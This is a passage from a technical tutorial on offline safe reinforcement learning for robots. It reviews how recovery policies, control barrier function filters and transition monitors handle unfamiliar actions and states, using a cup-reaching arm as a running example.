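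The strongest case for taking an unfamiliar action is a state in which every recorded action leads to an accident. Suppose a gripper is 10 cm from a cup and moving towards it at 0.3 m/s. Full braking, at 0.6 m/s², stops it within 7.5 cm. If the operators only ever braked half as hard, they needed 15 cm and hit the cup every time. Hard braking is then an OOD action and the only one that avoids a collision. After another tenth of a second without braking, the gripper is 7 cm from the cup and even full braking cannot stop it in time.

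### Dead ends and recovery

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-Ends Avoidance and Recovery* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) presents a policy for this case. In the paper, a *dead end* is a state from which every policy leads to failure, like the infeasible states described earlier. In any other state that is not yet a failure, some action leads to safety, whether or not the recordings contain it.

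Their method first trains a cost critic with IQL's expectile loss on recorded actions only, which keeps estimates for unrecorded actions out of its targets. It then trains a *recovery policy* by using the critic's gradient to lower the predicted cost, and this policy may choose unrecorded actions. Zhang and colleagues argue that an unknown action that may be safe is better than one that is certainly dangerous. During later online practice, a separate task policy is trained to maximize reward, and the recovery policy takes over when the predicted cost of a proposed action reaches a threshold.

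The theory behind the threshold assumes that outcomes are deterministic and that every dead end leads to failure within H steps. An action that enters a dead end then has a discounted cost of at least γ^H, or about 0.90 with γ = 0.99 and H = 10, while one that stays safe has a cost of 0 under the best recovery policy. The threshold can separate the two even when the critic's estimates have large errors, but the error for an action without data can be larger than the gap.

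In five simulated navigation tasks, the method greatly reduced accidents, but the finished policies still had violation rates of 1.8% to 9.1%. On one task, online training caused 236 violations, compared with 408 for Recovery RL, which the method builds on, and 12,375 for unprotected SAC. Replacing the slope-following step with IQL's weighted imitation produced an unsafe policy, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to states without safe recorded actions. However, this replacement changes how the policy uses the critic in every state, so the test doesn't isolate the benefit of trying unfamiliar actions.

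The offline data also make these 2023 results hard to transfer to a physical robot. The data contained two million steps, half of them random actions, and were selected to include many approaches to an accident. Few robot owners would allow such recordings, and when data are this varied, few actions are truly unknown.

### Unknown does not mean safe

An untested action has no record of accidents or successes. The recovery policy chooses the action with the lowest predicted risk, so it tends to pick actions whose risk the critic has underestimated. Suppose a recorded action has a 40% chance of an accident, and ten untested actions each have a 50% chance. If the critic's errors on the untested actions are independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the lowest of the ten estimates will be about 35% on average. The policy would usually choose an untested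 action, even though the recorded one is safer.

The argument for trying an unfamiliar action is much stronger when the known actions are almost certain to fail. If failure is certain, any chance of success is an improvement. But when the best recorded action fails 40% of the time, choosing an alternative requires evidence that it fails less often, and the recordings don't contain that evidence.

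Accidents also differ in severity. Zhang and colleagues assign a cost of 1 to every accident and end the episode there, so no untested action can turn out worse than a known failure. On a physical arm, an unfamiliar swing might miss the cup and hit someone's hand. If the engineer counts that injury as equal to 100 knocked-over cups, a 2% chance of it is worse than certainly knocking over one cup.

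Evidence about an unrecorded action can come from outside the dataset. In the braking example, the arm's design specifies how hard it can brake, so an engineer can make the case for hard braking by calculating the stopping distance, without any recording.

### Judging an action by where it leads

DOSER tries to separate good unfamiliar actions from bad ones by predicting their consequences. When its detector flags an action that the policy proposes, training continues as follows:

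1. A model of the recorded behaviour generates ten familiar actions, and the critic picks the best.
2. A dynamics model, trained on the recordings, predicts the next state after the unfamiliar action and after that familiar one.
3. The unfamiliar action counts as *detrimental* if its predicted next state is itself unfamiliar, or has a lower value than the state after the familiar action. Otherwise it counts as *beneficial*.

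Training pulls the critic's estimate for a detrimental action towards the lowest possible return, which is −366 for HalfCheetah. For a beneficial action, the target is

$$\eta\,\big[\,Q(s,a_{\text{id}})+V(s'_{\pi})-V(s'_{\text{id}})\,\big],\qquad \eta=0.9$$

Here a_id is the best familiar action, s′_id is the state it leads to, and s′_π is the state after the unfamiliar action. The bonus is the difference between the values of these two states.

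In the cup task, suppose the gripper has 0.6 m to go and the best familiar action is 0.3 m/s. A step at 1 m/s would leave the arm moving faster than in any recording, so the next state should count as unfamiliar and the action as detrimental. A step at 0.35 m/s may pass the state check. If it does, the action is beneficial, because it brings the gripper half a centimetre closer than a step at 0.3 m/s, a difference worth 0.0014.

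However, its target is only 0.9 × (0.818 + 0.0014), or about 0.74, while the familiar speed has a value of 0.82. A policy that followed these values would still choose 0.3 m/s. For positive values, the target exceeds the familiar action's value only when the bonus is more than a ninth of that value. DOSER may therefore help mainly by reducing the penalty on promising actions while still limiting their estimates. When Wang and colleagues raised η to 1, performance fell slightly on one dataset, which they attributed to mild overestimation.

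The comparison has two other weaknesses. It omits the immediate reward, so an action can count as beneficial even if it loses more reward now than it gains from a better next state. It also relies on a value function V that DOSER fits by applying an expectile directly to the Bellman targets, which IQL avoids because doing so favours risky actions. This bias hardly matters in MuJoCo, where the same action in the same state always has the same result, but it could matter on a physical robot.

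### Steering back to familiar states

Other methods use unfamiliar actions to get the robot out of unfamiliar states. SCAS, from Mao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with OOD State Correction and OOD Action Suppression*, adds random noise to a recorded state s to create a shifted state ŝ. It then trains the policy π to reach the recorded next state s′ from there, by maximising

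$$\mathbb{E}\Big[e^{\alpha(V(s')-V(s))}\,\log M\big(s'\,|\,\hat s,\pi(\hat s)\big)\Big]$$

M is the dynamics model's probability of reaching s′, and the exponential gives more weight to recorded steps that raised the value. Suppose the noise shifts the gripper 2 cm left of its recorded path. To reach the next recorded position on time, the policy must move it sideways at 0.2 m/s, which the operators may never have done there.

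Mao and colleagues prove that, in unshifted states, the policy that maximises this term stays within the support of the behaviour policy. In theory, SCAS thus favours familiar actions in familiar states and allows unfamiliar ones that lead back to those states. But the proof covers only this term, and a policy that also maximises the critic's estimates can still choose actions outside the support.

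*Variational OOD State Correction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Jiang and Tan, 2026) presents Density-Aware Safety Perception (DASP). DASP gives the policy a bonus for actions whose predicted next state lies where the data are dense, rather than steering it towards a particular recorded state. The bonus stops growing above a threshold, so a robot already in a familiar state gets no extra bonus for seeking the most common ones.

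Jiang and colleagues describe dense regions as safe, but the states around a habitual mistake, such as clipping the cup's handle, are also dense. An empty corner of the table that nobody used is sparse, though moving there may be harmless.

They tested recovery by pushing simulated robots into unfamiliar states and compared DASP with OSR, a 2023 method with the same aim. The table gives scores with no pushes and with the largest pushes.

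| Robot | DASP, no push | DASP, large push | Loss | OSR, no push | OSR, large push | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 70.4 | 54.6 | 22% | 67.1 | 50.8 | 24% |
| Hopper | 108.6 | 89.5 | 18% | 105.5 | 94.7 | 10% |
| Walker2d | 108.6 | 89.1 | 18% | 102.0 | 88.6 | 13% |

DASP kept the higher score on two of the three robots, but OSR lost a smaller share of its score on two. Jiang and colleagues list losses of only 14% to 21% for DASP, but those figures don't match the scores they report. The losses in the table come from dividing one score by the other.

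When the datasets were cut to between 200,000 and 800,000 steps, DASP and OSR still performed much better than SPOT, a method that restricts actions but doesn't correct states. This suggests that correcting states helps when data are limited, although recording even 200,000 steps on the arm would take more than five hours.

### The dynamics model has the same gap

DOSER, SCAS and DASP all evaluate untested actions with a dynamics model trained on the same recordings as the critic. If the recordings lack an action, the model has to extrapolate, just as the critic does.

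Suppose the arm can also choose how hard to grip, and the operators always held a paper cup gently. The model may predict that a grip three times as strong also ends with the cup in the gripper. That predicted state is familiar and valuable, so DOSER would classify the action as beneficial, but in reality the grip would crush the cup. The state check can't catch this mistake because it examines only the predicted state.

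A dynamics model has advantages over a critic because it predicts one step instead of a whole future, and its training targets come from the data instead of its own estimates. Some motion is also easy to extrapolate, since the same rule applies when an arm moves 3 cm in a tenth of a second at 0.3 m/s and when it moves 10 cm at 1 m/s. Predictions are harder when something slips, breaks or collides, which is also when accidents happen.

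Wang and colleagues tested how the accuracy of DOSER's dynamics model affects performance by replacing the model, trained for 100,000 steps, with versions saved after 10,000 and 20,000 steps. Performance fell on both HalfCheetah datasets they tried. On one of them, it could fall below that of a version that uses no dynamics model and penalises every unfamiliar action equally.

Wang and colleagues also trained five dynamics models and treated an unfamiliar action as detrimental when the models' predictions differed widely. This check rejected fewer than 5% of actions and brought no noticeable improvement. They see this as a sign that the original model extrapolates reasonably well, but add that five models may be too few to capture the uncertainty. The check also can't detect an error that all five models share, because their predictions would still be similar.

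DOSER's theoretical guarantee doesn't remove the problem. It assumes a limit on the model's error for every state-action pair, including those missing from the data, and measures that error as a distance from 0 to 2. If both the model and the robot are deterministic, the distance is 2 whenever the predicted state is off by even a micrometre. The guarantee then provides very little information about how well the policy will do.

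Jiang and colleagues criticise SCAS for relying on a separately trained dynamics model. DASP avoids the separate training but predicts the next state with the same networks that estimate density, so one error can affect both the prediction and the density estimate. They checked DASP's predictions against the simulator's true dynamics. On HalfCheetah, actions from a well-trained policy scored 0.61 with the true next states and 0.64 with DASP's predictions, while random actions scored 0.37 and 0.38. The scores are close, but telling a trained policy from random movement is much easier than recognising a grip that is slightly too tight.

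### How much does selective treatment help?

On nine MuJoCo datasets, DOSER averaged 93.2, compared with 93.0 for A2PR, a 2024 method, and 77.6 for CQL. The 0.2 lead over A2PR means little, because DOSER's figures come from four training runs per dataset and Wang and colleagues took the other methods' scores from earlier papers. DOSER scored higher than A2PR on three datasets, lower on five and the same on one.

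Wang and colleagues themselves describe A2PR as restricting policy learning to an approximation of the data's support, so its nearly identical average is a reason to doubt that these tasks require unfamiliar actions.

The ablation, which removes parts of DOSER, is more informative. One version penalises all flagged actions, another penalises only the detrimental ones, and the full method also adds the target for beneficial ones.

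| Dataset | Uniform penalties | Selective penalties | Full DOSER |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, medium-replay | 58.8 | 61.9 | 63.0 |
| Hopper, medium | 102.1 | 99.4 | 104.0 |
| Walker2d, medium-replay | 94.1 | 93.0 | 94.4 |
| Average of all nine | 91.6 | 92.1 | 93.2 |

The 4.2-point gain on HalfCheetah medium-replay is larger than variation between runs would readily explain. But the average gain is only 1.6 points, and selective penalties alone did worse than uniform ones on three of the nine datasets. Wang and colleagues kept all other settings fixed, but they had found that a strong penalty suits narrow datasets and a weak one suits varied datasets, so retuning the uniform version might reduce the gap.

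The critic gives actions labeled beneficial higher values than those labeled detrimental. This is weak evidence that the labels are right, because training pushes the values in those directions. Testing the labels would require taking both kinds of action in the simulator and comparing the actual returns.

All of these scores measure reward. DOSER has no cost critic, so "beneficial" means only that an action is predicted to lead to a familiar state of higher reward value. A faster approach that endangers the cup can count as beneficial if the reward doesn't penalize the danger.

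### Are unfamiliar actions still the main problem?

In *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2024) questioned the field's focus on improving critics. They considered two other causes of poor performance: *policy extraction*, the step that turns a critic into a policy, and the policy's behaviour in states missing from the data.

They trained critics and policies on different amounts of data in eight simulated environments, for a total of 15,488 runs. The critic's training didn't depend on the policy, so they could extract several policies from the same critic. They compared three ways to do this: IQL's weighted imitation, choosing the best of several actions sampled from a cloned policy, and following the critic's gradient with an added imitation term, as TD3+BC does. The table gives some of the scores, which are comparable only within a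 row.

| Task and critic | Weighted imitation | Best of several samples | Slope with imitation term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, exploratory data, IQL | 99 | 140 | 191 |
| Kitchen arm, IQL | 80 | 75 | 86 |
| Large ant maze, IQL | 12 | 24 | 17 |
| Large ant maze, recorded next actions | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Arm with camera images, IQL | 23 | 14 | 20 |

Following the slope roughly matched or beat weighted imitation in 15 of 16 settings. The exception was the camera-guided arm with an IQL critic, though weighted imitation came last on that task with a different critic. In the large ant maze, the choice of critic mattered more than the extraction method.

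Park and colleagues suggest that following the slope helps partly because it allows some extrapolation, while weighted imitation only produces mixtures of recorded actions. Following the slope also makes better use of small datasets, because a few rows can dominate training in weighted imitation. An action with weight e¹⁰, for example, counts about 3,000 times as much as one with weight e². The Walker data came from exploratory policies and cover many actions, so the large gain there may not come from unfamiliar ones.

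To study how policies handle unfamiliar states, researchers in one study let offline-trained policies practise online in six tasks and measured how far their actions differed from an expert's. In many tasks, the difference shrank only in states that the policy itself visited. It stayed flat in recorded states, which the researchers took as a sign that offline methods may already learn about as well as they can there, though the error could still be large. The measure can also mislead, because a policy that steers left around a box is counted as wrong if the expert steers right.

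These results don't show that OOD actions are harmless in training, because all the critics in the study learned without evaluating unrecorded actions, which avoids the most dangerous feedback loop. The results suggest that, for critics trained this way, further pessimism may help less than better policy extraction or wider coverage of states. On two tasks, noisier expert data generally gave better policies than cleaner data, because the robot saw more situations.

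Park and colleagues also improved many policies by adjusting each action at run time with a ← a + β∇ₐQ(s,a), which shifts the action toward a higher value as estimated by the critic. With β = 0.05 and the cup task's true slope of 0.8 per m/s, the arm speeds up by 0.04 m/s. If the critic's estimate of the slope is ten times too high, the arm speeds up by 0.4 m/s. The adjustment uses only the reward critic, so higher simulated scores don't establish that it is safe.

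*Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (2025) complicates the 2024 conclusion. It found that offline methods improved little with more data on complex tasks that require many steps. Changing the policy type, network, critic ensemble or regularisation did not substantially fix this across the tasks. The paper hypothesises that long tasks harm both value learning and policy learning. This fits the ant-maze exception and implies that the critic is partly responsible for the poor results.

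*Decoupling Policy Extraction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds on the work of Park and colleagues but recommends a different solution. It keeps the critic out of policy training, where the critic's errors can grow. A model of the recorded behaviour proposes actions, and the critic only selects among them at run time. The paper reports that this separation improves policies more effectively, but missing or extremely rare good behaviours limit performance. If the model never proposes a good action, drawing more candidates can't help, and the robot needs new data or has to extrapolate.

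## Can unfamiliar actions be stopped while the robot is running?

The methods so far act during training, so the finished policy can still propose an action that the data do not contain. A *safety filter* checks each proposal before the motors carry it out. On the cup-reaching arm, the loop repeats ten times a second:

1. The computer reads the state, and the policy proposes an action.
2. The filter predicts whether that action would lead to danger, or to a situation that the filter cannot judge.
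3. The filter passes the action unchanged, corrects it, or hands control to a *fallback*, such as braking to a stop.
4. The motors execute the result, and a separate monitor can compare the outcome with a prediction.

A filter's task is easier than a reward critic's because it only has to separate acceptable actions from unacceptable ones. But a filter trained on the same recordings as the critic has to extrapolate at 1 m/s, like the critic.

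### The nearest permitted action

A *control barrier function* B(x) assigns a number to each state x. States with B(x) ≥ 0 form the permitted set, and the filter limits how fast B may fall, so that it never drops below zero. The usual theory assumes that the action u enters the equations of motion linearly:

$$\dot x=f(x)+g(x)\,u$$

B is a control barrier function if, in every state of a region containing the permitted set, some available action satisfies

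$$\nabla B(x)\cdot\big(f(x)+g(x)u\big)+\alpha B(x)\ge 0$$

The first term is the rate at which B changes under action u, and α is a positive constant. (The general definition allows any suitable increasing function of B in place of αB.) B can fall quickly when the robot is far inside the permitted set, but it cannot fall at all at the edge, where B = 0. If a smooth enough policy always satisfies this condition, the robot can never leave the permitted set, a property known as *forward invariance*.

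The filter finds the permitted action closest to the policy's proposal, u_p, by solving a *quadratic program*:

$$\min_u\ \|u-u_p\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \nabla B(x)\cdot\big(f(x)+g(x)u\big)+\alpha B(x)\ge 0$$

The action must also stay within the motors' limits. If the proposal already satisfies both conditions, the filter leaves it alone.

Braking in front of the cup gives a one-dimensional example. Let d be the distance to the cup and v the speed towards it. The action is now an acceleration, between −0.6 and 0.6 m/s², because an arm cannot change its speed instantly. A natural barrier is the distance that would remain after full braking, B = d − v²/1.2. With this B, the condition becomes

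$$u\le 0.6\left(\frac{\alpha B}{v}-1\right)$$

The table gives the limit at a speed of 0.3 m/s with α = 5 per second.

| Distance to cup | B | Highest permitted acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 60 cm | 52.5 cm | 4.65 m/s², more than the arm can produce |
| 10 cm | 2.5 cm | −0.35 m/s² |
| 7.5 cm | 0 | −0.6 m/s², full braking |
| 7 cm | −0.5 cm | −0.65 m/s², which the arm cannot reach |

If the policy proposes speeding up at 0.2 m/s², the filter allows it when the robot is 60 cm from the obstacle. At 10 cm, the filter makes the robot brake at 0.35 m/s² instead. At 7 cm, the optimization program has no solution because the robot can no longer avoid a collision.

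The invariance proof assumes that the condition holds at every instant, but the arm's computer acts only every tenth of a second. With α = 12, the filter would allow an acceleration of 0 at 10 cm. The gripper would then travel 3 cm before the next check, and at 7 cm it would be too close to stop in time. A smaller α leaves more room for this delay, and a faster loop shortens it.

Here an engineer could write down B, f and g from the arm's design. For a robot that sees through a camera or handles loose objects, these functions may be unknown, and researchers have tried to learn them from recordings.

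### A barrier that also avoids unfamiliar states

*Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Offline Data with Conservatism* (Tabbara and Sibai, 2025) trains a neural network to represent the barrier function B, using recorded states labelled safe or unsafe. The training loss pushes B above zero at safe states and below zero at unsafe ones. It also penalises violations of the barrier condition on recorded safe transitions, and abrupt changes in B between consecutive states.

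These terms say nothing about states missing from the recordings, so the network might rate a toppled cup as safe. Tabbara and Sibai therefore add a term modelled on CQL's penalty for unfamiliar actions. From each safe recorded state, a learned dynamics model predicts the next state x′_v for several random actions v, and training lowers

$$\tau\ln\sum_v \exp\big(B(x'_v)/\tau\big)$$

This is a smooth approximation of the maximum, and it becomes more accurate as τ gets smaller. As in CQL, the highest-rated states receive most of the downward push. The other terms keep B from falling at recorded safe states, so it should be low mainly at unfamiliar ones. The result is a *conservative control barrier function*, or CCBF.

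A CCBF blocks an unfamiliar action only if the dynamics model predicts that the action will lead towards a state with a low rating. A mistaken prediction, as with the crushed paper cup, can therefore let a harmful action through.

Tabbara and Sibai compared their filter with a plain learned barrier, which lacks the conservative term, and with iDBF, a 2023 method. iDBF treats the state after a random action as unsafe if a cloned policy gives that action a low probability density. The table shows their results on a simulated navigation task that used camera images, with 50 runs per combination. A run could count as a success despite a collision.

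| Policy | No filter | Plain barrier | iDBF | CCBF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloned from all recordings | 36% collided, 98% succeeded | 6%, 68% | 14%, 96% | 0%, 86% |
| Cloned from safe recordings | 22%, 92% | 16%, 78% | 10%, 98% | 0%, 94% |
| Hand-designed controller | – | 20%, 34% | 80%, 94% | 4%, 58% |

Zero collisions in 50 runs is compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 6%. In a simpler version of the task, where the filter received exact positions, neither CCBF nor the plain barrier had any collisions in 500 runs per policy. The experiments therefore showed a benefit from the conservative term only when the filter used images.

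In the simpler version, the hand-designed controller collided in every run despite iDBF. Tabbara and Sibai explain that the recorded paths lay close together, so a random, unfamiliar action from one path often led to a familiar state on another, which iDBF labelled unsafe.

A filter can also make a policy more dangerous. Five policies for Swimmer, a simulated swimming robot with a speed limit, had an average normalised cost of 1.49 without a filter, where 1 is the limit. The plain barrier raised the average to 2.34 and iDBF raised it to 5.1, while CCBF lowered it to 0.59. A filter changes the robot's actions and so moves it into states that neither the recordings nor the original policy would have reached, where the filter's estimates may be wrong. Even with CCBF, the policy trained with a version of BCQ exceeded the limit on both Swimmer and Hopper.

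All of these tests were in simulation, and Tabbara and Sibai offer no formal guarantee. When a network is used as B, the invariance theorem applies only if the network satisfies the barrier condition everywhere in the permitted set. Training checks the condition only at recorded transitions.

### Keeping unrecorded actions out of the barrier's training

Tayal, Tayal and colleagues (2025), in *V-OCBF*, avoid the dynamics model while training the barrier. They start from a function ℓ(x) that is negative in a failure, such as a collision, and positive otherwise. B then learns towards the earlier hazard target with the signs reversed:

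$$y_B=(1-\gamma)\,\ell(x)+\gamma\min\big(\ell(x),B(x')\big)$$

where x′ is the recorded next state.

V-OCBF uses the expectile loss from IQL to favour the safer recorded outcomes, because fitting the average target would reflect how safe the operators were, including their mistakes.

V-OCBF omits IQL's second function, which averages over chance outcomes, so a lucky outcome can make a state look safer than it is. As Tayal and colleagues say, the expectile is less sensitive to lucky outcomes than a plain maximum, but some of the bias remains.

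At run time, the quadratic program still needs f and g, so V-OCBF learns a dynamics model. The program can choose any action within the motors' limits, so the robot may execute a correction that isn't in the recorded data, even though V-OCBF trains the barrier only on recorded actions.

The clearest test used a simulated vehicle that had to steer around an obstacle. Each result covers 500 episodes with five random seeds.

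| Method | Safe episodes |
|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning, no filter | 48.9% |
| Cloning with a plain learned barrier | 92.5% |
| Cloning with iDBF | 92.9% |
| Cloning with CCBF | 93.6% |
| FISOR | 95.8% |
| Cloning with V-OCBF | 98.3% |
| Cloning with V-OCBF and the true dynamics | 99.5% |

When Tayal and colleagues trained the barrier through a learned dynamics model, the share of safe episodes fell to 94.6%. This supports their decision to use the model only at run time. Judging by the last two rows, errors in the run-time model seem to account for many of the remaining failures, although the difference between those rows is close to the variation between seeds.

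Their theorem guarantees that the robot stays in the permitted set for one step if the barrier and its derivatives are exact. They say that approximation errors can break this guarantee, and they describe the safety of the learned filter as an empirical result.

### Certifying another policy's proposals

The discount in V-OCBF's target weakens warnings about distant violations, as it does in the hazard critics discussed earlier. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, replace the discounted value with a yes-or-no label. Their method, MoViL, starts with every state that is not itself a violation, then removes states in layers. Layer k keeps only the states from which the robot can stay safe for k more steps.

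Suppose the gripper is 7 cm from the cup, moving at 0.3 m/s, and brakes fully. It covers 2.7, 2.1, 1.5 and 0.9 cm in the next four steps, a total of 7.2 cm, so it hits the cup in the fourth step. This state therefore passes the first three layers and is removed at the fourth. A state where a collision is unavoidable is labeled 0, no matter how many steps away the collision is.

To learn these layers from recordings, MoViL labels a transition 1 if it caused no violation and its next state belonged to the previous layer. A classifier estimates the chance that a transition from each state is labeled 1, and the state stays if that chance is at least 10%. States from which an operator stayed safe for k steps remain in layer k whatever the classifier predicts, because wrongly removing one state can cause further wrong removals.

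Two more networks then estimate whether an action leads to a state in the final set. The robot's main policy simply imitates the low-cost recordings with the highest rewards. If both networks give its proposed action a score of at least 0.99, the robot executes it. Otherwise, a cost critic compares that action with nine randomly altered copies, and the robot takes the one with the lowest predicted cost.

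This fallback can choose an action that has not passed certification, including the one the networks have just rejected. If none of the ten candidates is safe, the robot still executes one of them.

Wang and Zhang checked the learned set on a simulated car whose safe states they could calculate numerically. MoViL wrongly accepted 0.42% of the unsafe states and wrongly rejected 0.62% of the safe ones. FISOR accepted no unsafe states but rejected 5.52% of the safe ones. The 200,000 training transitions included steering commands chosen at random or set to the physical limits, giving much broader coverage than careful operators would provide.

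MoViL stayed within the average cost limit on all 17 simulated running, circling and driving tasks. Its normalised cost averaged 0.04 on the eight running and circling tasks and 0.03 on the nine driving tasks. FISOR averaged 0.17 and 0.38, and exceeded the limit on one driving task. The limit was 10, so a normalised cost of 0.04 is an average cost of 0.4 per episode, but Wang and Zhang's formulation of the problem allows no violations.

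Without a filter, the cloned policy came close to the limit on the running and circling tasks but stayed under it on average, which shows how much selecting the recordings had already achieved. Always choosing the candidate with the lowest predicted cost gave less reward and more cost than the full method, so certification helped partly by leaving good proposals unchanged.

MoViL performed about as well on three tasks when its safety classifiers used only 25% of the data as when they used all of it. This is encouraging for small datasets, but the cloned policy and the cost critic still used the full dataset.

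The theorem behind MoViL assumes that outcomes are deterministic and that the operators had a large enough chance of choosing a safe continuation throughout the set of states it guarantees will be recovered. The state classifier must also never overestimate that chance by as much as the 10% threshold. Even if these conditions hold, the theorem covers the set of states but not the networks that certify actions. Those networks learned only from recorded actions, so a score of 0.99 for an unfamiliar action is another extrapolation.

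The filter in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) explicitly checks for unfamiliar actions. It works in a latent space, a compact learned representation of the robot's situation, and rejects an action if the epistemic uncertainty about it exceeds a threshold or if the safety value of the predicted next state is too low.

In training, excessive uncertainty counts as a failure and gets a fixed negative safety margin, −κ. Bootstrapping then propagates this negative value to earlier states, so the robot can turn away before it reaches a state where every action is uncertain. If uncertainty is estimated from disagreement between models, a dangerous action can still go undetected when all the models make the same error.

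A filter that rejects every uncertain action could also block the hard braking that was the only way to avoid the cup in the earlier example.

### Watching what happens after the action

A filter checks an action before the robot takes it, whereas a transition monitor compares the resulting state with a prediction. The monitor can therefore detect changes that checking the proposed action would miss. For example, if a joint jams, the policy may propose a familiar speed that the arm never reaches. But the monitor can only prevent the next action, because the action that triggered the alarm has already finished.

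Prashant and colleagues distinguish *state-based* OOD execution, in which the robot enters a state it rarely saw in training, from *environment-based* OOD execution, in which the same action in the same state now has different results. Their monitor uses five conditional variational autoencoders (CVAEs) to reconstruct each new state from the previous one, and high reconstruction errors indicate a problem. Its overall AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.88 across four simulated tasks. PEDM, a 2023 monitor that predicts the next state with an ensemble of dynamics models, scored 0.65 to 0.80 on the same tasks.

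Prashant and colleagues also claim a guaranteed detection rate of 1 − δ. Their procedure sets a threshold that a fraction δ of the errors from familiar transitions fall below, and raises an alarm when the errors of all five networks exceed it. With δ = 0.05, 95% of familiar errors exceed that threshold too. If the five errors were independent, 77% of familiar transitions would set off an alarm, and if they rose and fell together, the share would be closer to 95%.

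The guarantee also needs an assumption about unfamiliar transitions, such as that their errors are at least as large as those of familiar transitions. Calibration data from the training environment cannot confirm this, because it only shows how often the detector flags familiar transitions. Estimating how often it detects unfamiliar ones requires evidence about those transitions.

Different monitors detect different faults. *Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro, 2021), an early test of three uncertainty methods on altered simulated physics and corrupted images, found that ensembles worked best. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) compared eight detectors on nine kinds of anomaly and found no overall winner. Corrupted observations were easy to detect. A score based on the density of states worked best for stuck actuators, and PEDM worked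 best when the dynamics changed, although its alarms involved a trade-off with delay. These first results come from a single simulated spacecraft-landing task, LunarLander, so the ranking may not carry over to a robot arm.

Detection delay matters because the robot keeps moving. If a monitor needs three transitions (0.3 s) to detect a fault, a gripper moving at 0.3 m/s travels 9 cm before the alarm and another 7.5 cm while braking. To stop before reaching the cup, the gripper must be at least 16.5 cm away when the fault begins.

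### Do alarms prevent accidents?

Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Can you trust your Agent?*. They trained a policy for a simulated seven-jointed arm to pick up a box and move it to a target, which it did in 99 of 100 episodes. They then changed the task in five ways that were not part of its training and ran 100 episodes with each change. They counted an episode as dangerous if the box fell to the floor, or fell more than 10 cm onto the table.

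Three monitors were tested on these episodes. One measured the distance from each state to the nearest recorded state, another predicted the next several states from the recent history, and the third was PEDM. By AUROC, the usual measure, all three did well at separating the changed tasks from the original, with averages of 0.89 or 0.90.

The researchers then replayed each dangerous episode, stopping the arm earlier and earlier until they found the last moment when stopping still prevented the fall. An alarm counted as timely only if it came before that moment. The table gives the results for PEDM, which had the best average. Its thresholds were set so that 99% of familiar data raised no alarm.

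| Change | Dangerous episodes | Preventable by stopping | Average warning needed | Timely alarms | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger box | 52 | 51 | 13 steps | 98% | 98% |
| Heavier box | 30 | 30 | 19 steps | 43% | 56% |
| Sphere instead of box | 36 | 32 | 16 steps | 81% | 98% |
| Box near table edge | 12 | 11 | 10 steps | 75% | 52% |
| Moving box | 68 | 27 | 20 steps | 29% | 100% |

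On average, PEDM gave a timely alarm in 65% of the dangerous cases and a false alarm in 81% of the harmless ones. The other two monitors did worse on both measures, with 52% and 55% timely alarms and 85% and 84% false ones. Most of the false alarms were responses to real changes that turned out to be harmless, because the policy often handled a larger box or a sphere without dropping it.

A high AUROC for unfamiliarity is therefore weak evidence that the robot can be stopped in time. For example, the heavy box's weight has no effect on the arm until the gripper lifts it, and by then the box can fall. The 2024 study covers one simulated arm, so its rates do not describe newer detectors, but they face the same delay whenever the first evidence of a fault comes on contact.

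### Every alarm needs a safe response

In 41 of the 68 dangerous episodes with the moving box, stopping the arm would not have prevented the fall at any point the researchers tried, because the box kept moving on its own. A better detector cannot fix this problem, since stopping the arm was itself an inadequate fallback.

The arm also needs enough distance to stop. If it can brake at 0.6 m/s², stopping from 1 m/s takes 83 cm, but the cup was only 60 cm away at the start of the reach. Even an accurate alarm comes too late if the arm has already reached that speed, so the filter has to reject the earlier commands that would have brought the arm up to it.

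A learned *recovery policy* can respond more flexibly. The 2023 method for avoiding dead ends builds on *Recovery RL* (2020). Both switch between a task policy, which pursues only reward, and a recovery policy. *Recovery RL* first uses offline data containing violations to learn which zones are dangerous.

In six simulated domains, Recovery RL traded off violations against task successes 2 to 20 times more efficiently than the best earlier methods. On a physical robot that had to avoid obstacles using images, the improvement was threefold. These ratios do not show how many accidents occurred, and the physical robot kept learning from new trials, so its violations happened on the hardware. Newer methods have since surpassed Recovery RL in simulation, but its switch between two policies remains in use. MoViL's cost-based fallback is a simple version of that switch.

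Recordings of accidents are not always available. Reichlin, Marchetti and colleagues (2022), in *Back to the Manifold*, built a recovery policy from successful demonstrations only. It estimates how densely the demonstrations cover each gripper position and moves the gripper in the direction in which that density rises. Instead of switching, the arm executes a weighted average:

$$\tilde\pi(s)=\bar\rho\,\pi(s)+(1-\bar\rho)\,\pi_R(s)$$

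Here π is the cloned policy, π_R is the recovery policy, and ρ̄ is the density rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. The cloned policy has most of the control in familiar positions, and the recovery policy has most of it in unfamiliar ones.

On a physical YuMi arm with 120 demonstrations, recovery raised the success rate for dropping an object into a bin from 25% (5 of 20 trials) to 55% (11 of 20). When the researchers first pushed the gripper off course, the rate rose from 10% to 70%. In a second task, pushing the object, the rate rose only from 20% to 25%.

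These trials measured success, not harm. The shortest way back to a familiar position might pass through an obstacle, and the density contains no information about obstacles. A weighted average can also be worse than either of the actions it combines, as with the average of the two detours around the box.

### Small risks add up

A filter makes its decision again at every step, so a low rate of misses can still produce a high risk. Suppose 5% of a policy's proposals are dangerous and the filter catches 98% of them. The chance of a missed dangerous action at any one step is then 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.1%. The arm makes 600 decisions a minute, and if the misses are independent, the chance of at least one in that minute is

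$$1-0.999^{600}\approx 45\%$$

The same calculation applies to whole episodes. V-OCBF kept 98.3% of episodes safe in the vehicle test. At that rate, there is about a 50% chance of at least one unsafe episode in 40 episodes.

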